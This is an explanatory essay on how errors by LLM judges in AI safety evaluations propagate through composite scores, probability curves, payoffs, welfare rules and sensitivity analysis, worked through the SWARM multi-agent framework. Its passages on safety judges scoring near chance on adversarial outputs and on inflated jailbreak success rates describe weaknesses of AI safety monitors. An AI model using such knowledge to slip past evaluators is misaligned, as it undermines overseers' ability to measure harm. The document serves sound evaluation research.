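# How evaluator bias propagates through composite safety metrics and welfare models

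## From a judge's score to a welfare figure

A safety evaluation of an AI system usually produces a number, such as a rate of harmful outputs, an expected loss, or an estimate of how well off everyone affected would be. The first step is for a judge, either a person or, now often, a language model, to read and score the system's outputs. If the judge is wrong, the final number may be wrong too, but by how much depends on the later steps, which can magnify, reduce or hide the judge's error.

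According to *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026), language models took over much of this work because they are cheap, scale easily and often agree well with human raters. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, describes automated evaluations, which often use a language model as grader, as "increasingly central" to how organisations compare AI systems. But a judge that agrees with human raters in ordinary conditions may still be inaccurate in harder ones. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that safety judges performed close to chance on the outputs of adversarial attacks.

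The chain has five stages. First, the judge scores behaviour. A formula then combines several scores into one composite, and a curve converts the composite into a probability that the behaviour was good or bad. The next stage assigns payoffs (gains and losses) to each possibility. Finally, a welfare function combines the payoffs of several parties into a single figure.

### One interaction in SWARM

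All five stages appear in SWARM, a simulation framework for studying populations of AI agents that do business with one another. Aiersilan and Savitt (2026) introduced it in *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems*. Each interaction is either beneficial or harmful, but nobody can observe which, so the framework estimates it from outward signs.

Suppose one agent, the initiator, asks another, the counterparty, to clean a data file. The job mostly succeeds after one round of rework and one rejection by a verifier, and nobody flags a misuse of tools. Task progress is 0.8 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the change in the counterparty's engagement, which Aiersilan and Savitt regard as a noisy social signal, is 0.4 on the same scale. In a deployed system, a judge would supply some of these readings, most obviously by acting as the verifier. The paper's main simulations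 use no judge. Instead, the program draws the signals from distributions that Aiersilan and Savitt assumed for each type of agent. An honest agent's task progress, for example, comes from a normal distribution centred on 0.8.

The second stage is a weighted sum:

v = 0.4 × task progress + 0.2 × rework term + 0.2 × verifier term + 0.2 × engagement

After n rounds of rework, the rework term is 2 × 0.3ⁿ − 1, which falls from 1 towards −1 as n grows. One round gives −0.4. The verifier term is the average of 2 × 0.4ʳ − 1 for r rejections and 2 × 0.5ᶠ − 1 for f tool misuse flags. With one rejection and no flags, these are −0.2 and 1, so the verifier term is 0.4. The composite score for the data-cleaning job is then 0.32 − 0.08 + 0.08 + 0.08 = 0.40.

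Aiersilan and Savitt say they count task progress double because it is the only signal that measures the outcome directly, and weight the others equally to avoid favouring one kind of failure over another. But the terms are scaled differently, so equal weights do not quite make the failures count equally. A first round of rework lowers v by 0.28, a first rejection by 0.12, and a first flag for tool misuse, arguably the most safety-relevant of the three, by only 0.10.

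The third stage converts v into p, the probability that the interaction was beneficial, by means of the logistic curve:

p = 1/(1 + exp(−kv)), with k = 2

For v = 0.40 this gives p = 0.69. The curve assumes that a score of zero means a probability of one half, whatever share of interactions is in fact harmful. And since v cannot exceed 1, p cannot exceed 0.88, so even a flawless interaction is assigned a 12 per cent chance of harm. The probabilities are calibrated if, for example, interactions given p = 0.69 turn out well about 69 per cent of the time, and only a comparison with trusted labels can establish that. Aiersilan and Savitt describe the conversion as calibrated in their introduction, but among the paper's limitations they call it an "uncalibrated proxy mapping" and "a stark simplification".

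Payoffs come next. A beneficial interaction creates a surplus s⁺ for the two agents, and a harmful one costs them s⁻. A harmful interaction also does damage h to the wider system. The expected values are:

expected surplus S = p·s⁺ − (1 − p)·s⁻

expected harm E = (1 − p)·h

SWARM's baseline sets s⁺ = 2, s⁻ = 1 and h = 2, so the data-cleaning job has an expected surplus of 1.07 and an expected harm of 0.62. None of these values comes from data. Three of the paper's seven scenarios use larger values, so their payoffs are not directly comparable with the baseline's.

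The two agents then divide the surplus:

initiator's payoff = θ·S − τ − cₐ − ρₐ·E + w·rₐ

counterparty's payoff = (1 − θ)·S + τ − c_b − ρ_b·E + w·r_b

Here θ is the initiator's share (one half in every scenario), τ is a payment from initiator to counterparty, and each c is an agent's costs from governance measures such as taxes and audits. The terms in r reward a good reputation, with weight w. Each ρ sets how much of the expected harm the agent bears. With no payment, no governance costs, no change in reputation and both ρ at zero, each agent gets about 0.53, and the 0.62 of harm falls on others.

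SWARM also reports toxicity, a safety measure that doesn't use the payoffs. Toxicity is the mean of 1 − p over all accepted interactions, and the job above would contribute 0.31 to that mean. The measure therefore depends on the rule for accepting interactions, which Aiersilan and Savitt list as under-specified among their limitations. *When the Judge Should Not Decide* (2026) argues more generally that the validity of an evaluation is a property of the judge combined with the rule that uses its score. A lenient judge that does little damage when its scores are averaged does a good deal of damage when they determine which interactions are accepted.

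### Adding up the parties

The last step is to combine the two payoffs into one welfare figure. Aiersilan and Savitt report welfare but give no formula for it. Their figures fall linearly as ρ rises, as a plain sum of the agents' payoffs would. If welfare is a sum, ρ determines how much the harm counts. The total leaves out the harm when both agents' ρ is zero, counts it once when each is one half, and counts it twice when each is one. On the baseline values, an interaction adds to welfare whenever p is above one third if the harm is left out, but only when p is above 0.6 if it is counted once. The SWARM project's own web page, *System-Wide Assessment of Risk in Multi-agent Systems*, attributes the higher welfare of less honest populations to a "measurement artifact" of this kind, which disappears once ρ reaches 0.5.

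A sum is only one of the available rules. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 1,535 high-stakes scenarios in the form of two-player games, sets out three. Utilitarian welfare is the sum of the payoffs, Rawlsian welfare is the lowest payoff, and Nash welfare is the product of the players' gains, where each player's gain is their payoff minus the lowest payoff they could have received in the game. The rules can each rank a different outcome highest, as they do below for two parties whose worst possible payoff is zero.

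| Outcome | Payoffs | Sum | Product of gains | Lowest payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 and 1 | **10** | 9 | 1 |
| B | 6 and 3 | 9 | **18** | 3 |
| C | 4 and 4 | 8 | 16 | **4** |

The rules also require different kinds of comparison between parties. Summing payoffs lets one party's gain cancel another's loss, so the payoffs must be in a common unit. Ranking by the lowest payoff requires payoff levels that are comparable across parties. Multiplying payoffs requires neither, because doubling one party's payoffs doubles every product and leaves the ranking unchanged.

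In GT-HARMBENCH, the three rules picked the same best outcome in 90 per cent of scenarios. Every disagreement came from Chicken, the game in which each player does best by standing firm while the other gives way, and both do worst if neither gives way. In Chicken, the sum often scores mutual restraint the same as an outcome in which one side concedes, while the other two rules select mutual restraint alone. The agreement between the rules is only partly reassuring, because the benchmark contains only symmetric games and two rules that agree on the best outcome can still give it very different figures.

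SWARM's baseline splits the surplus equally, so both agents have the same payoff and the choice of welfare rule makes little difference. The choice matters more if the outsiders who bear the harm count as a third party, with a payoff of −0.62. The payoffs for the data-cleaning job then sum to 0.45, but the lowest is −0.62, so the same evidence makes the job good if welfare is the sum of the payoffs and bad if it is the lowest payoff.

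### Bias, noise and shared error

Collecting more data affects systematic and random errors in the judge's scores differently. The JCGM, the international committee that maintains the standard vocabulary of measurement, defines systematic error, here called bias, as the component of measurement error that "in replicate measurements remains constant or varies in a ...". Random error, or noise, varies unpredictably from one measurement to the next, and its average is generally assumed to be zero.

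Noise is the easier of the two to deal with. If a judge's repeated scores for the same transcript have a standard deviation of 0.10, the mean of 25 independent scores has a standard deviation of only 0.02. This does require repeated scoring, and *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) points out that a design with a single run per item gives no way to compute its noise floor.

*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) provides an example of evaluator bias. Two judges, one from the Qwen family of models and one from the Gemini family, scored the same 2,070 records of agents at work. On one measure, scored from 0 to 1, their scores correlated at 0.92, but Gemini's averaged 0.60 and Qwen's 0.43. The average absolute gap between their scores equaled the difference in means, 0.17, so Gemini must have scored at least as high as Qwen on practically every record. At least one of the judges is biased, but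 the comparison doesn't show which. On another measure, Gemini scored slightly lower than Qwen, so it is not consistently the more generous judge.

In the SWARM example, a verifier that always lets the flawed attempt through would raise v from 0.40 to 0.52 and p from 0.69 to 0.74 on every such job, so repetition cannot expose the bias. For that reason, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), which treats every stage of a pipeline as a source of error, analyzes only reliability and leaves the judge's correctness to be checked against outside ground truth.

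Shared error is an error common to many items. For example, if a judge passes any answer that contains a disclaimer, and 300 of 1,000 test answers contain one, the judge makes the same mistake 300 times. It will repeat that mistake on another 1,000 similar answers. *Ask Which, Not How Good* calls running more items "futile" against one component of the error in judge-scored benchmarks.

Judges can share errors with one another as well, which weakens the usual remedy of a panel. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, on 1,000 items for which 100 people each had supplied labels. All nine were wrong together on 51 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. A standard formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent votes that k judges are worth:

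k / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

where r is the average correlation between their errors. Kohli measured r = 0.39, which makes nine judges worth 2.2. The task was not a safety task, but *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports something similar for ten judges comparing pairs of model answers, where a lower correlation of 0.21 left about 3.5 independent votes.

### Facts, model form and values

The judge's true positive rate is the share of harmful outputs that it labels harmful, and its true negative rate is the share of harmless outputs that it labels harmless. Both rates are empirical, and evaluators can estimate them from a calibration set, a sample of outputs that people have labeled carefully. However, according to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most pipelines treat the judge's labels as ground truth or correct them by rule of thumb.

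The shape of the curve that converts scores to probabilities is a choice of model form. In SWARM, doubling k from 2 to 4 would raise the data-cleaning job's p from 0.69 to 0.83 and cut its expected harm from 0.62 to 0.34, even though the job itself is unchanged. Labels help here too, because an evaluator can check how many interactions with scores near 0.40 turned out well. With few labels, though, several curves will fit about equally well but differ at the extremes, where the worst harms are likely to be.

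Labels cannot settle value judgements, such as whether to rank outcomes by their sum or by their lowest payoff, or whether to include harm to outsiders in the total. Chehbouni and colleagues argue that value judgements enter at every stage of measurement, and note that safety assessments often reduce complicated notions of harm to a yes or no before any formula is applied. Some inputs are harder to classify as facts or values. If the composite score only predicts whether an interaction was beneficial, its weights are factual and an evaluator could fit them to labels, but if the weights express how much each kind of failure matters, they are value judgements. The harm h combines the damage a bad interaction causes with how much that damage should count.

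An evaluator with a limited budget needs to know which of these stages contributes most to the uncertainty in the final figure. Paying for more human labels is poor value if the choice of welfare function changes the result more than the judge's error rates do. No published study appears to have traced a judge's error through all five stages and divided the final uncertainty among them, so any answer has to rely on studies of parts of the pipeline and on worked examples. The evaluator also has to decide how to report the result honestly. NIST, the US standards institute, warns that common ways of reporting benchmark results may rest on implicit assumptions and fail to quantify uncertainty accurately, and a welfare figure rests on more such assumptions than a benchmark score does.

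## What each stage does to an error, worked out mathematically

The gain of a stage is the change in its output per unit change in its input. A stage amplifies an error if its gain is above 1 and damps it if its gain is below 1. The gains of successive stages multiply if the error is small enough that each stage is nearly linear over that range. Errors below are given in both absolute and percentage terms, because an error can be small in one and large in the other. Numbers without a named source are worked examples, not measurements.

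### From labels to a harm rate

Suppose a judge has a true positive rate and a true negative rate of 0.9, and reads 1,000 outputs of which 20 are harmful. It flags 18 of the 20, but also 98 of the 980 harmless ones. A true harm rate of 2 per cent therefore reads as 11.6 per cent. The general formula, which statisticians have long applied to imperfect medical tests, is:

observed rate = J × true rate + (1 − true negative rate)

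Here J is the judge's discrimination, meaning the true positive rate plus the true negative rate minus one. It equals 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for a useless one and 0.8 in this example.

An imperfect judge also shrinks real differences between models, because it multiplies them by J. If a second model has a true harm rate of 7 per cent, the judge reports 15.6 per cent, and the gap between the two models narrows from 5 percentage points to 4. The ratio of their harm rates shrinks more, from 3.5 to 1.3. An evaluator who wants to recover the true rates has to divide by J, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that this multiplies the sampling variance by 1/J², or about 1.6 here.

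An error in the judge's true positive rate shifts the measured harm rate in proportion to the share of harmful outputs, and an error in its true negative rate shifts it in proportion to the share of harmless ones. If 2 per cent of outputs are harmful and both rates are 0.9, the measured harm rate is 11.6 per cent. Raising the true positive rate to 1 increases it to 11.8 per cent, slightly further from the true value, while raising the true negative rate to 1 instead reduces it to 1.8 per cent. When harm is this rare, a change in the false alarm rate therefore affects the estimate about fifty times as much as an equal change in the miss rate, although the miss rate is what matters if the aim is to catch individual harmful outputs.

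*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that a judge's errors bias the measured rate upward when the true rate is low and downward when it is high. In the paper's example, a judge accepts 30 per cent of wrong answers and rejects 10 per cent of right ones, so it overstates a model's accuracy when the true figure is below 75 per cent and understates it above that. For the harm judge above, the change from overstating to understating comes at 50 per cent.

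A pass mark has to be converted with the same formula. If no more than 5 per cent of outputs may be harmful, the equivalent limit on this judge's readings is 14 per cent. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) builds this conversion into its statistical test. Without it, no model could pass, because the readings never fall below 10 per cent.

The calculation that gaps shrink to 0.8 of their size assumes that the judge makes each kind of error at the same rate on both models. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where this assumption fails. Attacks on two systems succeed exactly half the time, and the judge is right about 80 per cent of each system's outputs, yet it measures a success rate of 0.60 for one system and 0.46 for the other. Those measurements imply false alarm rates of 0.30 and 0.16, and the difference between these rates equals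 the spurious gap of 0.14. A judge can therefore be equally accurate on both systems and still create a gap between them. The paper also cites a practical case, in which researchers noticed that their judges often mistook a harmless habit of Claude 2.1 for harm, but rarely made this mistake with other models.

### When one flag in many tries is enough

Tests of resistance to attack often try each request many times and count a failure if the judge flags any of the responses. If each try has an independent chance f of a false alarm, a perfectly harmless model fails a request with probability:

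1 − (1 − f)ᴺ

With a false alarm rate f of 2 per cent and N = 50 tries, the judge would fail the harmless model on 64 per cent of requests. When f is very small, this way of counting can multiply the judge's error by nearly N, which here is almost fiftyfold. It also hides real differences between models as failure rates approach 100 per cent. The judge from the previous example, with its 10 per cent false alarm rate, would fail the harmless model on 99.5 per cent of requests, leaving almost no room for a dangerous model to score worse.

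The figure of 64 per cent is a worst case, because it treats false alarms as independent and equally likely on every request. If they always fell on the same 2 per cent of requests, extra tries would leave the reading at 2 per cent. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the results of repeated attacks also depend on how successes are spread across requests. They repeatedly sampled responses to 100 harmful prompts from two Llama 2 chat models, using 49 sampling settings. The success rate of a single response stayed near 0.2 except at the highest settings of temperature, which controls randomness. But the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 tries rose with temperature, because many prompts went from almost no chance of success to a small one.

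The effect on published results can be large. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that, with 100 tries per request, the success rate was 100 per cent according to a judge that looked only for refusal phrases, but about 42 per cent according to manual inspection. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Best-of-N, an attack that keeps trying random variations of a prompt, had the highest reported success rate. It had the lowest once the researchers multiplied each attack's score by the share of the judge's flags that were correct.

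False alarms also make up a larger share of the flags when true successes are rarer. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports this for an automatic verifier that checked a model's answers to mathematics problems. Human checkers found that 28 per cent of the accepted answers were wrong on problems that needed two attempts, and 49 per cent on problems that needed five to eight. Similarly, in safety tests, the judge's mistakes make up more of the measured failure rate as the model gets safer. With a 2 per cent false alarm rate and a true positive rate of 0.9, about half the flags are false if 2 per cent of responses are harmful, and 92 per cent are false if only 0.2 per cent are.

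*A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged responses per request rather than stopping at the first. In the worked example, requiring two flagged responses out of 50 would cut the harmless model's failure rate from 64 to 26 per cent.

### The weighted sum and the curve

When the judge supplies a graded signal rather than a label, as in SWARM, the error first enters a weighted sum, which multiplies it by the signal's weight (0.2 for the verifier term). Independent errors in several signals partly cancel. If all four of SWARM's signals had independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.10, the error in the composite v would have a standard deviation of 0.053. If a single judge scored all four signals 0.10 too high, v would also be 0.10 too high, because the weights add up to 1.

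The slope of the logistic curve gives the gain of the next stage. Daunizeau (2017), in *Semi-analytical approximations to statistical moments of sigmoid and softmax mappings*, derives it for the standard curve as p(1 − p), and a steepness of k multiplies it by k. The gain from one signal to the probability p is therefore:

weight × k × p(1 − p)

The curve's own gain is largest at p = 0.5 and falls towards zero as p approaches 0 or 1. With k = 2, it never exceeds one half.

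Take a judge that scores the verifier term 0.5 too high, slightly less than the 0.6 that the term loses at a first rejection. This moves v by 0.1. On SWARM's baseline payoffs, the expected surplus is 3p − 1 and the expected harm is 2(1 − p), so the effect is as follows:

| True v | p | Surplus | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 → 0.550 | 0.50 → 0.65 (+30%) | 1.00 → 0.90 (−10%) |
| 0.8 | 0.832 → 0.858 | 1.50 → 1.57 (+5%) | 0.34 → 0.28 (−16%) |

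The flat end of the curve damps the error in the surplus, but not the percentage error in the harm. Harm is small there, so even a small change in p changes it by a large percentage. The curve therefore does little to reduce the percentage error when an evaluator reports the expected harm from a mostly safe system.

A steeper curve concentrates the gain in the middle. Doubling k to 4 doubles the gain at v = 0 and roughly halves it at v = 0.8.

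The weights also affect p. Aiersilan and Savitt compared three sets, and the mean p of honest agents rose from 0.68 with equal weights to 0.87 with most of the weight on task progress. With the baseline payoffs, that would raise their mean surplus by about half. Aiersilan and Savitt conclude that the ranking of agents is robust, which is a weaker claim than that the welfare figure is stable. The table with these means also gives adversarial agents a mean p of 0.098 with the default weights and 0.034 with the heaviest weight on task progress. Both are below 0.119, the lowest value possible on the curve with k = 2, so either the table was calculated with a different curve or it contains a mistake.

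### Payoffs and the break-even point

Payoffs are straight-line functions of p, so their gain is the same everywhere. On the baseline values it is 3 for the surplus and −2 for the harm. The net value of an interaction, surplus minus harm, is:

(3p − 1) − 2(1 − p) = 5p − 3

The gain of 5 undoes much of the damping in the earlier stages. For the data-cleaning job, with p = 0.69, the gains are 0.2 for the weight, 0.43 for the curve and 5 for the payoffs, and their product is 0.43. If the verifier misses the one rejection, the verifier term is 0.6 too high, and the job's net value comes out as 0.69 instead of 0.45, which is more than 50% too high.

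Net value is zero at p = 0.6, which corresponds to v = 0.20. Near that point, an error can change the sign of the estimate. At v = 0.15, the net value is −0.13. Adding the same 0.1 to v raises the estimate to +0.11, so a slightly lenient verifier makes a harmful interaction appear worthwhile.

Percentage error has no upper limit near break-even, where the net value is a small difference between two larger quantities. An error of 0.02 in p always changes the net value by 0.10, which is 10 per cent of the net value at p = 0.8, 100 per cent at p = 0.62 and 1,000 per cent at p = 0.602. A large percentage error close to break-even may therefore be unimportant in itself, and it is more useful to check whether the sign of the net value is secure. On these payoffs, it is secure only if p is further from 0.6 than the likely error in p.

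### How noise turns into bias

Noise averages out in a straight-line stage, because equal errors in opposite directions cancel, but in a curved stage it shifts the average. Suppose the true v is 0.6 and the judge's noise makes it read 1.0 half the time and 0.2 the other half. The readings average 0.6, for which p is 0.769, but they convert to 0.881 and 0.599, which average 0.740. The average is lower because the curve flattens towards the top, so the high reading raises p by less than the low reading reduces it. Bell-shaped noise with the same standard deviation gives a similar mean of about 0.743.

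Daunizeau's second-order approximation shows what the bias depends on. For noise with standard deviation σ in v, it is roughly:

½ × k² × p(1 − p) × (1 − 2p) × σ²

The factor (1 − 2p) is negative when p is above one half and positive when it is below, so noise pulls the mean towards 0.5. A noisy judge therefore makes good interactions look worse and bad ones look better. The bias grows with the square of the noise, at least while the noise is moderate. Holmes, Arps and Reale (2026) computed exact means that confirm this pattern in *Inferential applications of the moments of the logit-normal distribution*. In SWARM's units, their figures correspond to v = 0.5, where p is 0.731. Noise of 0.05 in v lowers the mean only slightly, to 0.7306, but noise of 0.5 lowers it to 0.697. The payoff stage multiplies these shifts by 5, so the larger one reduces the interaction's net value by about a quarter.

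Averaging over more interactions does not remove the bias. In the example with v = 0.6, the mean over 1,000 similar interactions has a standard error of 0.004, while the bias is −0.029. Averaging repeated scores of the same interaction before the conversion does reduce the bias. With 25 independent scores, it cuts the noise to a fifth and the bias to about −0.001. Converting each score separately and then averaging the 25 probabilities leaves the bias unchanged.

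Whether 0.740 is wrong depends on where the curve comes from and what the spread of ±0.4 represents. If the curve relates the true v to the probability of a good outcome, 0.769 is right and 0.740 is biased. If an evaluator fitted the curve to past readings from the same noisy judge, the fit already accounts for the noise, and less noisy scores would need a new curve. If the spread is the evaluator's own uncertainty about a single interaction, 0.740 is the correct expected value, and 0.769 is too high because it ignores that uncertainty.

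### Acceptance thresholds

A rule that accepts interactions above some value of p acts like an infinitely steep curve. A small error in the score doesn't change whether an interaction counts unless the score is close to the threshold, where the error can add or remove the whole interaction.

Suppose 1,000 proposed interactions have true values of v spread evenly from −0.3 to 0.7, and the rule accepts those with p of at least 0.6, the break-even point. Suppose also that the judge's leniency adds 0.1 to every v.

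| | Correct scores | Lenient judge, as reported | Lenient judge, in truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactions accepted | 497 | 597 | 597 |
| Mean 1 − p (toxicity) | 0.292 | 0.274 | 0.314 |
| Total expected harm | 290 | 327 | 375 |
| Total net value | 269 | 377 | 256 |

The lenient judge admits 100 extra interactions, all worse than break-even. True toxicity rises, but reported toxicity falls because the judge also inflates the scores of everything it admits, so safety appears to have improved.

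The true loss of net value is only 12, or 5 per cent, because the extra interactions are all close to break-even. The loss grows with the square of the error, so doubling the leniency would raise it to about 49. Total harm, by contrast, immediately rises by 29 per cent, because an interaction near break-even has a fair amount of both harm and surplus. A lenient threshold therefore looks much less damaging in a welfare figure that offsets harm against surplus than in one that reports harm alone.

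Noise has a related effect even if it averages zero. An interaction whose true score is just below the threshold is accepted only when its error is positive, and one whose true score is just above is rejected only when its error is negative. Overestimates are therefore overrepresented in the accepted group, which makes its average score too high.

### Averages and shared error

Once the interactions are scored, the last stage combines them. If the shared error has variance τ² and each item's independent error has variance σ², averaging n items shrinks only the second:

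variance of the average = σ²/n + τ²

With σ = 0.4 and τ = 0.05, the standard error is 0.064 for 100 items, 0.052 for 1,000 and 0.050 for 10,000, and it never falls below 0.05. An evaluator who ignored the shared error would report a standard error of 0.004 for 10,000 items, which makes the confidence interval about twelve times too narrow. This explains why conventional 95 per cent confidence intervals in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* contained the right answer less often as the number of items grew. If the welfare figure is a total instead of an average, the typical independent error grows with the square root of n and the shared error grows with n.

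Part of the shared error cancels when the aim is to compare systems. A judge that is equally generous to everyone raises both averages by the same amount. A judge that favours one system's style does not, and *Ask Which, Not How Good* shows that this second component limits what one judge can establish. However many items there are, the reliability of the scores, meaning the share of their variance that reflects real differences between systems, cannot exceed:

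variance between systems / (variance between systems + variance from the judge's preferences among systems)

For MT-Bench, a widely used conversation benchmark, the limit was 0.60 across nine judges and 0.80 across the six most recent ones. In a separate test on 11 systems, the limit rose to 0.99 when judges compared two answers directly, in both orders, so the limit depends heavily on how the evaluator poses the question.

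Adding judges has a similar limit. The number of independent votes given by the earlier formula never exceeds 1/r, where r is the average correlation between the judges' errors. For the nine judges that Kohli tested, that limit is about 2.6. More accurate judges may be no more independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, three leading models from different companies were right over 90 per cent of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so their three votes were worth only 1.4 independent ones. Repeated votes from one model can be even less independent. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimates correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between repeated votes from Qwen3 models, so even an unlimited number of votes would be worth barely more than one.

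These correlations describe mistakes on individual items. If those mistakes are unrelated from one item to the next, using more items still averages them out, however closely the judges agree. Adding judges or items does not reduce a leniency that all the judges share across all the items.

### The lowest score and the product

A welfare rule that uses the lowest payoff is biased downward by noise. Suppose ten parties all have a true payoff of 0.5, and each measurement has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The average of the ten measured payoffs has an expected value of 0.5, but the lowest has an expected value of 0.35, because it belongs to whichever party had the most unfavourable error. The bias grows with the number of parties, and with 100 the expected lowest payoff is 0.25. Noise creates an upward bias in the same way when a developer tests several versions of a model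 and publishes the best score.

The bias nearly disappears if one party is clearly worse off than the rest. That party's error then passes into the result with a gain of 1, and errors about everyone else have no effect. A shared error does not add to the bias either, because it shifts every payoff, and therefore the minimum, by the same amount. The distortion in a minimum comes from independent noise, which is the easiest kind of error to deal with in an average.

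Nash welfare multiplies the players' gains, so when the percentage errors in the gains are small, the percentage error in the product is roughly their sum. An error of a given absolute size therefore changes the product most when it affects the player with the smallest gain. If the gains are 9 and 1, overstating the smaller by 0.5 raises the product by 50 per cent but the sum by only 5 per cent.

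### The stages compared

In the table, "gain" refers to absolute changes unless it mentions percentages, and the numbers are those of the baseline examples.

| Stage | Gain | Amplifies an error when | Damps an error when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels to a harm rate | J for the true rate; the share of harmless outputs for false alarms | harm is rare, so false alarms dominate the reading | misses are the problem and harm is rare |
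| Any flag in N tries | up to N | false alarms are rare and independent | they recur on the same requests, or readings are near 100% |
| Weighted sum | the signal's weight | never, but an equal error in all signals passes in full | only one signal is wrong, or the errors are independent |
| Logistic curve | k·p(1 − p), at most 0.5 | k is above 4 and p is near 0.5 | p is near 0 or 1, except as a percentage of a small harm |
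| Payoffs | 5 for net value | always; the percentage error has no limit near break-even | the payoffs at stake are small |
| Acceptance threshold | zero, or the whole interaction | many interactions lie near the threshold | few do |
| Average | 1 for shared error; noise shrinks by 1/√n | never | the errors are independent |
| Lowest payoff | 1 for the party ranked lowest | many parties have similar payoffs, so noise becomes bias | the error concerns a party that is clearly better off |
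| Product of gains | percentage errors add | one party's gain is close to zero | the error concerns a party with a large gain |

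## Global sensitivity analysis with the judge's bias as an uncertain input

A gain describes how one stage scales an error of known size. When several errors of unknown size act at once, global sensitivity analysis varies all the uncertain inputs together and divides the output's variance among them.

Take an interaction like the data-cleaning job, and let the output be its net value:

net value = 3p − 1 − h(1 − p), with p = 1/(1 + exp(−kv))

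Suppose three inputs are uncertain. The judge's scores give v = 0.3, but the judge may be too lenient or too harsh by 0.1, so the true v is 0.2 or 0.4. The sharpness of the curve, k, is 1 or 3, and the harm, h, is 1 or 3. The ranges for k and h are invented, but they are centered on SWARM's settings of k = 2 and h = 2. Each input's two values are equally likely, and the inputs are independent.

### Changing one input at a time

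The usual check is to start from a baseline and change one input at a time. With v = 0.2, k = 1 and h = 1, the net value is 0.20. Raising v alone adds 0.20, raising k alone adds 0.38, and raising h alone subtracts 0.90. When all three inputs are high, the net value is 0.61, whereas adding the three separate changes to the baseline gives −0.12.

Even the sign of the sum is wrong because the inputs interact. A better score is worth more on a steeper curve, and a higher p prevents more damage when the potential harm is larger. Raising v from 0.2 to 0.4 adds 0.20 to the net value when k and h are both 1, but 0.74 when they are both 3, a case that an evaluator who varies one input at a time never tests.

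The problem gets worse as the number of inputs grows. *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (2010) gives a geometric proof that changing one input at a time is inefficient. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, picture the possible combinations of inputs as a box with the baseline at its centre. One-at-a-time changes all stay within the largest ball that fits inside the box, so they never reach the corners. With ten inputs, that ball fills only a quarter of one per cent of the box's volume.

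Interactions can account for most of the variance in a model's output, even when the model is small. In their paper introducing *sensobol*, a software package for these methods, Puy, Lo Piano and colleagues (2021) analysed a textbook model of population growth with three uncertain inputs. The inputs' individual effects together explained about a quarter of the variance in the final population, while the interaction between the growth rate and the initial population explained 67 per cent.

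### The two indices

Sobol′ (2001), in *Global sensitivity indices for nonlinear mathematical models and their Monte Carlo estimates*, shows that when the inputs are independent, the variance of an output y splits exactly into separate parts. There is one part for each input alone, one for each pair, one for each group of three, and so on:

V(y) = ΣVᵢ + ΣVᵢⱼ + … + V₁₂…d

With ten inputs there are 1,023 parts, too many to be useful, so analysts usually report two numbers per input. The first-order index is the share due to input xᵢ acting alone:

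Sᵢ = V[E(y | xᵢ)] / V(y)

To calculate the first-order index of xᵢ, we fix xᵢ at one value, average the output over all the other inputs, and repeat this for every value of xᵢ. The index is the variance of those averages divided by the total output variance. It equals the fraction by which the output variance would fall, on average, if we learned the true value of xᵢ. *Global Sensitivity Analysis. The Primer* (Saltelli, Ratto and colleagues, 2008) therefore recommends the index for deciding what to measure better.

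Homma and Saltelli (1996), in *Importance measures in global sensitivity analysis of nonlinear models*, introduced the total-effect index, which adds every interaction that involves xᵢ:

Tᵢ = E[V(y | all inputs except xᵢ)] / V(y)

The total effect of xᵢ is the share of the output variance that would remain, on average, if everything except xᵢ were known. Its main use is to identify inputs that an evaluator can fix at any value in their range without much effect on the result. Sobol′ proved that if the evaluator fixes an input at a random point in its range, there is at least an even chance that the mean squared error, as a share of the output variance, is less than three times the input's total effect.

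A low first-order index alone does not justify fixing an input. The *Primer* gives an example similar to a composite score, where four indicators are multiplied by uncertain weights and added up. The fourth indicator's weight has a first-order index of zero, because the indicator is as likely to be negative as positive and the effect of its weight averages out. But the weight's total-effect index is 0.58. An evaluator who looked only at first-order indices would fix all four weights and lose most of the variance.

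### Eight runs worked in full

Three inputs with two values each have eight combinations, so the indices for the example need no sampling.

| v | k | h | p | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0.550 | 0.199 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 3 | 0.550 | −0.701 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 1 | 0.646 | 0.583 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 3 | 0.646 | −0.126 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 0.599 | 0.395 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 3 | 0.599 | −0.408 |
| 0.4 | 3 | 1 | 0.769 | 1.074 |
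| 0.4 | 3 | 3 | 0.769 | 0.611 |

The eight net values have a mean of 0.203 and a variance of 0.301. The four runs with v = 0.2 average −0.011, and the four with v = 0.4 average 0.418. The variance of two equally likely numbers is the square of half the gap between them, here 0.215² = 0.046. Dividing by 0.301 gives the judge a first-order index of 15 per cent. The other two inputs work the same way:

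| Input | Mean at low value | Mean at high value | Variance of the means | First-order index | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge (v) | −0.011 | 0.418 | 0.046 | 15% | 19% |
| Sharpness (k) | −0.129 | 0.535 | 0.110 | 37% | 41% |
| Harm size (h) | 0.563 | −0.156 | 0.129 | 43% | 45% |

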